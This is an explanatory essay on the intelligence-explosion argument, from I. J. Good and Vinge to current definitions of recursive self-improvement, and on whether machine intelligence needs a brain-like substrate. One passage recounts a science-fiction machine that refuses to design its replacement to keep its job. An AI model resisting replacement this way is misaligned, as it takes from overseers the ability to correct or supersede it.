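# Can human-written software on networked computers improve itself into superintelligence, and would it need a brain-like substrate?

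## What is the claim, and what would count as a Singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines that can do AI research build more capable machines, which do the research better still, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Thorstad lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among its serious defenders since then. Writers on the subject usually call the end point superintelligence. Chalmers's standard for it is a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which the economist Tom Cunningham quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of the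 field's vocabulary.

The idea raises two questions. The first is whether software on ordinary chips can reach human intelligence, or whether a machine would need a substrate close to a brain. A substrate is the physical material and components in which a process runs, such as living neurons or silicon transistors. The second is whether feedback speeds up progress once software helps to write its successor, or whether progress slows down and stops. Good had opinions on both questions, but he didn't argue for everything he believed.

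### Good's argument

The core of the 1965 paper takes three sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
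5. The improvements do not shrink too much from one machine to the next, and they do not take too much longer to make.

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The reasoning is reasonable for the first round. The first ultraintelligent machine is presumably the best that human designers could build, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, if any improvement is possible. But comparing the machine with people doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be at design than the first, or how long the third would take to arrive. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total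 gain then never passes twenty points. Or suppose every redesign adds ten points but takes twice as long as the last, starting from one year. The fifth arrives after 31 years and the tenth after more than a thousand. In both cases there is no intelligence explosion, even though every machine builds a better one.

Good never argued that the gains would hold up. The nearest he came was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because people can already make brains by having children. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if such a machine were possible, one at double the cost could be ultraintelligent. His guess concerns only the cost of the first ultraintelligent machine. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement to keep its job. Good answered that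 such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the machine's motives but not the size of the improvements.

Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), has the same gap. He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive" development in science would then follow, again "unquestionably", and an endnote defines explosive as far faster than anything any science has seen. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there is none. An editor's note at the end of the essay raises a different doubt, that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence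 would take a very long time to make progress on them. This objection to premise 5 was in print three years before the famous version of the argument.

Chalmers later explicitly stated the kind of premise that Good needed. His "proportionality thesis", also in Cunningham's survey, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. "Always" makes this a strong claim, and economists have since modelled what happens when it fails. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and answer that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop has to wait for something that better software cannot supply.

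In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he called one more probable than not within the twentieth century. None was built in that century, which counts against his optimism about premise 1 but has no bearing on what would happen once such a machine existed.

### Vinge, and three meanings of a word

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, widened the claim. He described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

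- Engineers could develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

Every route except the biological one depends on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady progress of hardware. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a machine mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

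Vinge gave a reason to expect rapid improvement. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can simulate that test in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similarly large gap between themselves and us. The analogy gives some support to the idea that each round of improvement could be quicker than the last, but it doesn't address whether each round might also be harder.

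Vinge chose the name "Singularity" because he thought our models of the future stop working past this point. He wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future". Speed alone would not produce that effect. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking at the level of a dog would ever add up to a human insight. He also described a future in which the Singularity never comes. Individual neurons might compute far more than most experts believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware progress might then level off because nobody could automate the design of increasingly complex chips. People would live through what looked like a golden age but was also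 the end of progress.

The word is older than his essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach a "singularity" in human history. By 2009 the term had at least nine meanings (Sandberg, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Three of them cause most of the confusion.

Some writers, especially Ray Kurzweil, use "singularity" to mean accelerating change, in which technology feeds on itself and so advances along smooth, steepening curves. Vinge meant that we can't predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the strong forms of these two ideas contradict each other, because a forecaster who extends today's curves past that arrival to predict the inventions of 2099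 is assuming that the period can be predicted. Yudkowsky treated the intelligence explosion as a third school, while Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reports that people now often use "singularity" as another name for it.

The remaining meaning comes from mathematics, where a curve has a singularity if it reaches infinity at a finite point. If one redesign takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, then infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. Sandberg found hardly anyone who thinks this is plausible as a literal forecast. He complained that the shared name has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Such a model may still describe growth well until factors it leaves out dominate. The term "singular growth" distinguishes this pattern from the historical event.

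"Singularity", with a capital, refers to the event in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. This could happen without infinite or even accelerating growth. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, machine ability rises in a straight line until it passes human ability, which stays constant. Economists have proposed tests that are easier to check. According to Cunningham's survey, William Nordhaus places the Singularity at the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. His test measures the technology's effect on output, so a superhuman machine kept in a laboratory would not meet it.

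### What people write, and what training adds

"Human-written software" describes only part of a current AI system. It described the programs of Good's day well enough, although even in 1962 he remarked that the cliché about computers doing only what their programmers tell them was becoming less convincing. Engineers now write the training code, which sets up an artificial neural network, a program that computes with layers of weighted sums and is loosely modeled on neurons. Nobody writes the numbers in those sums, called weights, which come from training. In a language model, the training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the network for answers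 and actions that succeed.

Engineers put a scaffold around the finished model. This is ordinary code that gives the model tools, a memory and a procedure to follow, so that it can run programs or search files as well as produce text. The term "human-written" is becoming less accurate even for this outer layer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), as of May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase.

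All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation used or available. Engineers measure total compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and speed in FLOP per second. Training a model takes a large amount of compute in advance. Running the trained model to get answers or actions, called inference, takes additional compute each time. AI systems do research through inference, so the supply of chips limits how many such systems can work at once and how fast.

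Better software gets more out of that supply. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of capability requires, and it doubles when the requirement halves. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple illustration using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its text prediction by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is the main way a program could improve its successor without anyone building a new chip factory.

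### Two questions that come apart

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" built as physical hardware. He pictured many artificial neurons working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of the tuning serving as the strength of each connection. The machine would learn as a child does, from positive and negative reinforcement. Today's neural networks share this broad plan, but their neurons are calculations run on general-purpose chips.

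His reason was that the brain does an immense number of things in parallel and the computers of 1965 did not. But he allowed that a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations, because neurons are unreliable. The 1962 essay said only that brain-like networks "may be necessary" if programming alone fell short. He refused to speculate about later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was making a forecast about engineering when he predicted neural circuitry, and none of the five premises mentions a material.

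So the answers to the substrate and feedback questions can combine in any way. Software might match people at everything and then improve by smaller and smaller steps, which would show that silicon is enough but give no explosion. Or intelligence might need living tissue, and the feedback might still run. Good allowed for this in 1962, when he wrote that if machines hit a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. The substrate question bears on whether premise 1 is true of computers, while the feedback question is about premise 5.

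### Recursive self-improvement

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Cunningham and colleagues trace the term's popularity, and possibly its origin, to Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 onwards. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people now use the term in three incompatible ways.

The loosest definition of RSI covers any feedback from AI to AI development. OpenAI used this definition in a policy document quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026). It saw "early signs" of RSI because AI was already speeding up AI development. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. The commentator Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), requires a closed loop in which each generation brings bigger improvements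 than the last and friction does not cancel the gains.

The "self" in "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better systems, from a "hard" kind, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Good's argument requires only the easy kind.

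Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on which of these definitions is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. Recursive self-improvement has begun under the loose definition but not under Anthropic's, as the company said in June. It probably has not begun under Lambert's, because a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is growing.

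The loose sense of recursive self-improvement is the most practical, provided that the stronger claims get their own names. In this sense, it is a process in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then help produce the next. The drawback is that the term becomes less informative, since almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger claim that progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or compute. If this acceleration carries machine capability far past the human level in a short time, it is an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is the same as singular growth.

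The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor it helped build. Good's missing premise is about how the generation time and the gain per generation change from one round to the next.

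## Does intelligence depend on what it is made of?

Good's first premise, that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, holds for ordinary computers only if a program running on chips can match what a brain does. Many arguments that it can't are about consciousness, meaning whether being a system feels like anything. Intelligence is what the system can work out and do, so a proof that silicon never feels pain wouldn't show that it can't design a better chip.

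Self-improvement requires intelligence but not consciousness. If a program writes faster training code, the code runs just as fast whether or not the program experienced anything while writing it. In his 2010 paper on the Singularity, Chalmers therefore measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

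Intelligence and consciousness could still be connected. If consciousness helps produce intelligent behaviour, a system without it might fall short at some tasks. Chalmers sees little reason to doubt that a machine could reproduce whatever consciousness contributes to behaviour, although he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), had already set consciousness aside in a similar way. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the machine's body, so only its answers count. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing answered that this standard, taken to its extreme,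 would leave nobody sure that other people think either. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but believed that people could find out how well a machine plays the game without first solving that mystery.

### Organisation and material

Substrate independence is the claim that different materials can support the same capacity if they keep the right organisation. It is based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early version modelled on abstract computing machines. *A Set of Component Types as a Substrate for Intelligent Systems* (Głażewski, 2025) summarises functionalism as treating a system's organisation as a set of states and the rules for moving between them. Such a description includes nothing about the system's material. If functionalism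 is right, we should expect multiple realisation, where physically different systems can be in the same mental state. Hunger is a plausible example, since a dog and an octopus can both be hungry despite having very different nervous systems.

Głażewski complains that engineers use "substrate" for a material and neuroscientists use it for a structure. He proposes defining it as the set of component types that perform the elementary functions in a system, such as logic gates in a computer or neurons in a brain. An engineer can replace a component with one that is made differently, and nothing changes at the level of the whole system as long as the new component responds to its inputs in the same way. The electronics company Sharp, for example, has produced the Z80 microprocessor on glass.

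Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century, would have been a digital computer like any other, but it would have worked entirely with wheels and cards. Turing concluded that electricity cannot be what matters, even though brains and modern computers both use it. Electricity is just a convenient way to send signals quickly. He added that chemistry is at least as important as electricity in the nervous system, and that anyone looking for similarities between brains and computers should compare their functions mathematically.

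His deeper reason was that digital computers are universal. Suppose a wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A short table can describe this machine completely by listing the next position for every combination of current position and lever setting. A computer that stores the table can do everything the wheel does. A computer can imitate any machine that moves in distinct steps between a finite number of states in the same way, however many states there are. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000. One computer can therefore imitate any other if it has enough storage, enough speed and the right program. Turing qualified this result with the words "considerations of speed apart", and much of the modern dispute is about that qualification.

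Turing acknowledged that brains do not move in distinct steps. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so a digital computer might seem unable to match a brain. He replied with the example of a simpler continuous machine, an analogue calculator called the differential analyser. When asked for the value of pi, it gives a slightly wrong answer, and a digital computer can't predict the exact error. But the digital computer could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 percent chance of picking 3.14, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Likewise, a computer that is to match human ability has to give the right sort of answer, but not necessarily the one a particular brain would have given at that moment.

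The material sometimes contributes something that organisation alone can't. Głażewski compares an ordinary home computer, whose "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, with a computer that draws them from electrical noise in its diodes. Only the second produces true randomness, which comes from the physics of one component. But Turing observed that people can't normally tell from a machine's behaviour whether it contains a random element, because a machine can use the digits of pi instead. So for most tasks, the physical difference doesn't affect what the machine can do.

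### Copying a brain

Universality shows that a computer can imitate any step-by-step machine. It does not show that a computer can imitate a brain. Chalmers fills this gap with an argument from emulation, by which he means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
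3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

He supports the first step by arguing that every organ, including the brain, appears to be a complex system of parts that obey natural laws. The second assumes that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like. The third is close to true by definition if we measure intelligence by behaviour.

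The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the second step. He argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules and that no computational machine could ever emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that the brain might still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and that people could build such systems too. Today's language models are networks of this general kind, so the objection is weaker against them than against the rule-based programs Dreyfus had in mind. A more radical critic could deny the first step and hold that a nonphysical mind influences the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one.

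Even if the emulation argument is sound, it does little to show that an intelligence explosion would follow. Chalmers himself notes that beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulated people might speed up research by running on faster hardware or working in large groups, but they would need another method to build a mind better than their own. The argument also doesn't address computing power. People may be able to simulate microscopic processes as closely as they like but lack the computing power to simulate all of those in a brain.

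### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument for substrate independence is a thought experiment in which the brain is replaced piece by piece. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) presents a version that starts by replacing a single neuron with a silicon chip that does the same local job. Converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn the response back into electrical and chemical signals. When a chip replaces the neighbouring neuron as well, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the converters between them are no longer needed. The process continues until no neurons are left. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to play a part in the brain's organisation, chips replace them too.

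As long as each chip responds exactly as the old neuron did, the person's behaviour and ability to reason never change. The rest of the argument is about consciousness. Suppose the final all-silicon system feels nothing. Then experience either vanished at one particular replacement or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. If it faded, someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He is rational and awake but wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes that consciousness depends on a system's fine-grained organisation and not on its material. He offers this as a plausibility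 argument, not a proof.

Chalmers's thought experiment supports the case for machine intelligence less than it may seem to, because it assumes that a suitable chip exists. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and similar cells to realise the organisation that consciousness requires. In such a world, nobody could replace neurons with chips as the thought experiment describes.

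In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) argues that no such chip is possible. Neurons affect one another through the electric fields around them as well as through their synapses, and a substitute would have to reproduce these effects at the right speed. Parra compares a slow substitute to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds. Slowing everything down equally would preserve the relative timing, but Parra replies that a sufficiently detailed simulation of interacting fields might then take longer than the age of the universe. Mitchell Porter, a commenter who shares some of Parra's views on consciousness, answered that the extra processes in a neuron only show that the simulation has to be somewhat more fine-grained than people used to think.

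How detailed a copy of the brain must be depends on its purpose. Parra asks whether a copy would be conscious, and any omitted detail might matter to that. A machine that only has to be intelligent can differ from a brain in every component, provided it solves the same problems. So although the objection to exact replacement chips is a good reason to doubt the thought experiment, it is a poor reason to doubt machine intelligence.

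### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, made the most famous case against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions about them, or that the ones he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can never by itself produce understanding.

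Many readers reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than Searle makes it sound, because he assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him can amount to understanding it, which is what his critics deny. He accuses them in turn of assuming that the system must understand Chinese because it gives the right answers, and neither side has a neutral test that would settle the dispute.

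Other critics propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines the man following his rulebook to open and close valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse and the correct Chinese answers come out at the end. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. Chalmers replied in 1995 that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion suitably organised neurons to produce consciousness, and yet they do.

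Searle's positive view, biological naturalism, holds that brain processes cause mental states and that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. This does not require neurons. Searle allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff, and he thought only experiment could settle which materials would work, just as only experiment could settle whether photosynthesis is possible with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. He also accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded people as machines that think.

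Searle's argument is about understanding and consciousness, not intelligence in the behavioural sense. He stipulates that the room answers questions as well as a native speaker would, so it has that ability. If it answered questions about chip design equally well, engineers could build the chips. In the same paper, Searle said he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His emphasis on consciousness is explicit in a later book. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the book's main reasons begin with the claim that every mental phenomenon is actually or potentially conscious.

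Searle also argued that a simulation is not the real thing. His most quoted remark, according to Orange Pill Wiki's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is that nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to make anyone wet. This is true of rain, but a simulated calculation is still a calculation. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and a computer that simulates a mathematician writing a valid proof has produced a valid proof. Research on AI software is like calculation in this respect, because it produces code, text and experimental results that other people can check. Consciousness may be more like rain, in which case simulating it would not produce it.

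### Gödel's theorem

The objection from mathematical logic, unlike Searle's, is about intelligence. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within the system. A computer that derives theorems by fixed rules has the same limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can still see that such a statement is true, so the human mind must be more than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea further. According to Chalmers, Penrose holds that the brain is a physical mechanism but relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures.

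Turing had answered the basic argument eleven years before Lucas published it. He argued that although every particular machine has limits, people have only asserted, not proved, that the human intellect has none. Someone who finds a question that one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, and another machine may be able to answer it. People also often give wrong answers, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine fails.

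Lucas's argument is also weak because it needs human mathematicians to be consistent and to know that they are. Gödel's theorem guarantees a true but unprovable statement only for a consistent system. To see that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system contains no contradiction, and people have no general way to establish this for a complicated system, let alone for their own reasoning.

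Chalmers instead replies that an artificial intelligence need not be a conventional computer, so if Penrose were right, engineers could build devices that exploit the same quantum processes. This defends artificial intelligence in general, but not software on today's chips. The case for ordinary computers therefore has to rest on the objections to Penrose's argument itself, which seem strong enough. Even if some mathematical insight did lie beyond all algorithms, someone would still have to show that improving an AI system requires that kind of insight.

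### What living cells add

*Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) brings together several objections based on how brains work. Chirimuuta draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who has documented how much of the brain's signalling is chemical. Each neuron has a range of chemical sensors. Glial cells also take part, though neuroscientists often ignore them because they are not electrically excitable. The effects depend on details such as the shapes of particular proteins. Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to reproduce these interactions except by using the same chemistry.

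Defenders of substrate independence often point to computer models that capture some of what the brain does. Chirimuuta, citing the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, answers that these defenders confuse two kinds of abstraction. A scientist who models a brain area leaves out most of its details for convenience, whereas a mathematician's formal system has no physical details to leave out. A useful simplified model doesn't show that the brain itself runs a simple formal system or that the omitted details make no difference to what the brain does. Descriptions that are too general carry a related risk. Brains and laptops both "process information", but we learn very little from this about whether a laptop can do what a brain does.

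Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, adds that the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism is "porous". Many of the chemical chains that carry signals in neurons closely resemble those that keep cells alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also ties consciousness to life. He doubts that standard digital computers could be conscious, but allows that unconventional hardware such as analogue chips might be.

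Of these objections, Seth's is mainly about consciousness. Cao, Polger and Shapiro raise doubts about both consciousness and intelligence, since they ask whether any of the brain's functions would survive a change of material. Godfrey-Smith's point about metabolism also applies to both, but it is weaker as an argument about intelligence. Evolution builds new functions out of whatever cells already have, so we should expect signalling and metabolism to overlap in a brain whether or not thinking requires it.

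The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends the traditional view against this line of criticism. She accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but argues that a computation is still the implementation of a formal system, and formal systems do not depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that this makes the claim empty, because it hardly matters that the brain's computation can be copied in principle if doing so would take "a data centre the size of Asia".

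### Possible in principle, unworkable in practice

Chirimuuta's alternative is a concept she calls practical medium independence. A system has it if its functions satisfy two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have observed the system to do.

"Feasibly" means physically possible with the resources people can reasonably be expected to have. It is easy to make a brain model feasible or accurate if it doesn't have to be both. Present artificial networks that model brain areas are feasible but not accurate enough, because they track electrical signals only roughly and omit the chemistry. A complete molecular description might be accurate enough, but it would take far too much computing power to run. Universality, the idea that a general-purpose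 computer can in principle run any program, doesn't show that running the program is feasible. Babbage's mechanical engine could in principle run a modern word processor, but nobody could build one big and fast enough.

She then argues that brains lack practical medium independence, using a human arm as an example. If you signal with your arm and allow only two positions, each signal carries one bit. Using the full range of angles lets you send much more information, although your audience will sometimes misread the angle. This richer code relies on properties specific to arms, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. In general, a signalling system can convey more information with the same material by relying more on that material's specific properties.

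Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and nervous systems evolved under tight energy limits. Most signalling in the brain relies on local chemical reactions, which need little energy. Electrical spikes need more, and the brain uses them for signals that must travel far or be precisely timed. Designers of digital computers, by contrast, make most of the machine's physical properties irrelevant to the computation, then use further resources, such as fans, to stop those properties from interfering. Chirimuuta concludes that evolution would have favoured brains that depend heavily on their material, and that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware.

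Chirimuuta regards the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument about energy as a forerunner of her own. Thagard argued that even if human thinking is a kind of computation, running the same computation in another material might take too much energy. His argument applies to intelligence as well as consciousness, because a machine that needs more energy than anyone can supply cannot run.

This is the most serious objection to machine intelligence on ordinary chips, because it is consistent with everything Turing proved and challenges the qualification about speed. But it has three weaknesses. The first is that Chirimuuta does not estimate how much calculation a model of a neural circuit would need if it included the chemistry. She says such estimates would be needed to show whether the barrier is the present supply of energy or something closer to a physical impossibility. Without them, "infeasible"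 could mean anything from needing a lot of expensive electricity to needing a computer the size of a planet.

She also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, and she cites a team that got surprisingly good performance from an extremely simplified model of the cortex. Her argument from evolution is meant to show that the details probably matter. But natural selection favours brains that use little energy because animals have to find food. That can explain why a brain needs so little energy without showing that a more wasteful design would be less capable, and the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity to run one.

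The third weakness, which matters most for self-improvement, is that the second condition tests for a copy of the brain, since it requires a replacement to reproduce every known capacity of the brain. By "human-like" artificial general intelligence, Chirimuuta means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She leaves open that artificial networks already have, or could develop, an "alien" form of information processing that counts as intelligence. An alien intelligence that could do AI research would be enough for Good's argument. OpenAI's systems already carry out some research tasks, which is some evidence that this is possible. They still fall well short of a complete researcher, but they got this far on digital chips, without reproducing the chemistry of neurons.

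### Which neural requirements survive

Even the critics give little support to the strictest requirement, that only neurons can produce intelligence. Searle allowed for other chemistries, and Penrose's view allows for artificial devices that use the right physics. A requirement for some process that no algorithm can capture would be a barrier to software, but the main argument for it depends on an unproven claim about human mathematical insight.

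Consciousness may well require something like living tissue. None of the thought experiments settles the question, and people who think such material is necessary can accept everything that computers have achieved so far. If they are right, a program could still design its successor, though neither program would feel anything.

The strongest case for requiring a brain-like material applies to faithful copies of a human brain. Engineers might need living cells or a very similar material to reproduce everything a human brain can do in the way the brain does it, because a digital version could take too many resources to run. This would probably rule out brain emulation as a practical route to superintelligence. It would rule out other software only if human-level intelligence depends on the same details that make a digital copy of the brain so demanding.

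## How closely must a machine copy the brain?

A faithful digital copy of a human brain might take too many resources to run, but engineers who want an intelligent machine can copy much less than that. They have roughly four options:

- They could emulate a whole brain, neuron by neuron.
- They could copy only the brain's learning rules, and let a new network learn from scratch by those rules.
- They could borrow the loose idea of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and train the network by whatever method works.
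- They could borrow nothing and write all the rules by hand, as the programmers of early chess computers did.

Today's leading AI systems borrow little from the brain beyond weighted units. In 1962 Good thought the solution might well be a machine that combined brain-like networks with the features of an ordinary computer, which is a fair description of a language model in its scaffold. In an endnote to the same essay, he relayed R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural nets can be very misleading if the nets have too few components. The warning was sound, since neural networks looked unpromising for decades, until engineers in the 2010s learned to train networks with dozens or hundreds of layers.

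### Artificial and living neurons

An artificial neuron is one line of arithmetic:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that raises or lowers the total, and f is a simple function. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 3 and −1, and a constant of 0.5, the total is 1.5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. If the second input rises to 4, the total falls to −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. A network consists of many such neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

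The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems.

Living neurons send spikes, which are short bursts of electricity. Both their rate and their timing can carry information. Maggots, for example, have a neuron that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. An artificial neuron's output can represent a firing rate like this one, but it leaves out the timing of the spikes.

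Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's incoming signals, differ even more from the equation. Neuroscientists used to think of them as passive cables that added signals together, much as the weighted sum does, but *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that they do more. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can set off a local spike, so the branch can detect a coincidence before the cell body responds. Some human dendrites can respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once. A standard artificial neuron can't do this alone, so a network needs an extra layer.

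Artificial networks also omit the brain's neuromodulators, molecules that spread slowly through whole regions and change how circuits behave over seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that nobody would have any idea where to put them in an artificial network.

### A thousand artificial neurons for one real one

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. They stimulated synapses all over its dendrites with random patterns and recorded when it spiked. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

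The researchers first tried the method on a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold, and a single artificial neuron could imitate it. None of the ordinary fully connected networks they tried could imitate the realistic simulation. They succeeded only with a network that had seven layers of 128 units each and analysed how the input changed over time. If someone picked one moment when the simulated neuron spiked and another when it didn't, this network would give the first a higher chance of a spike about 99 percent of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of these networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

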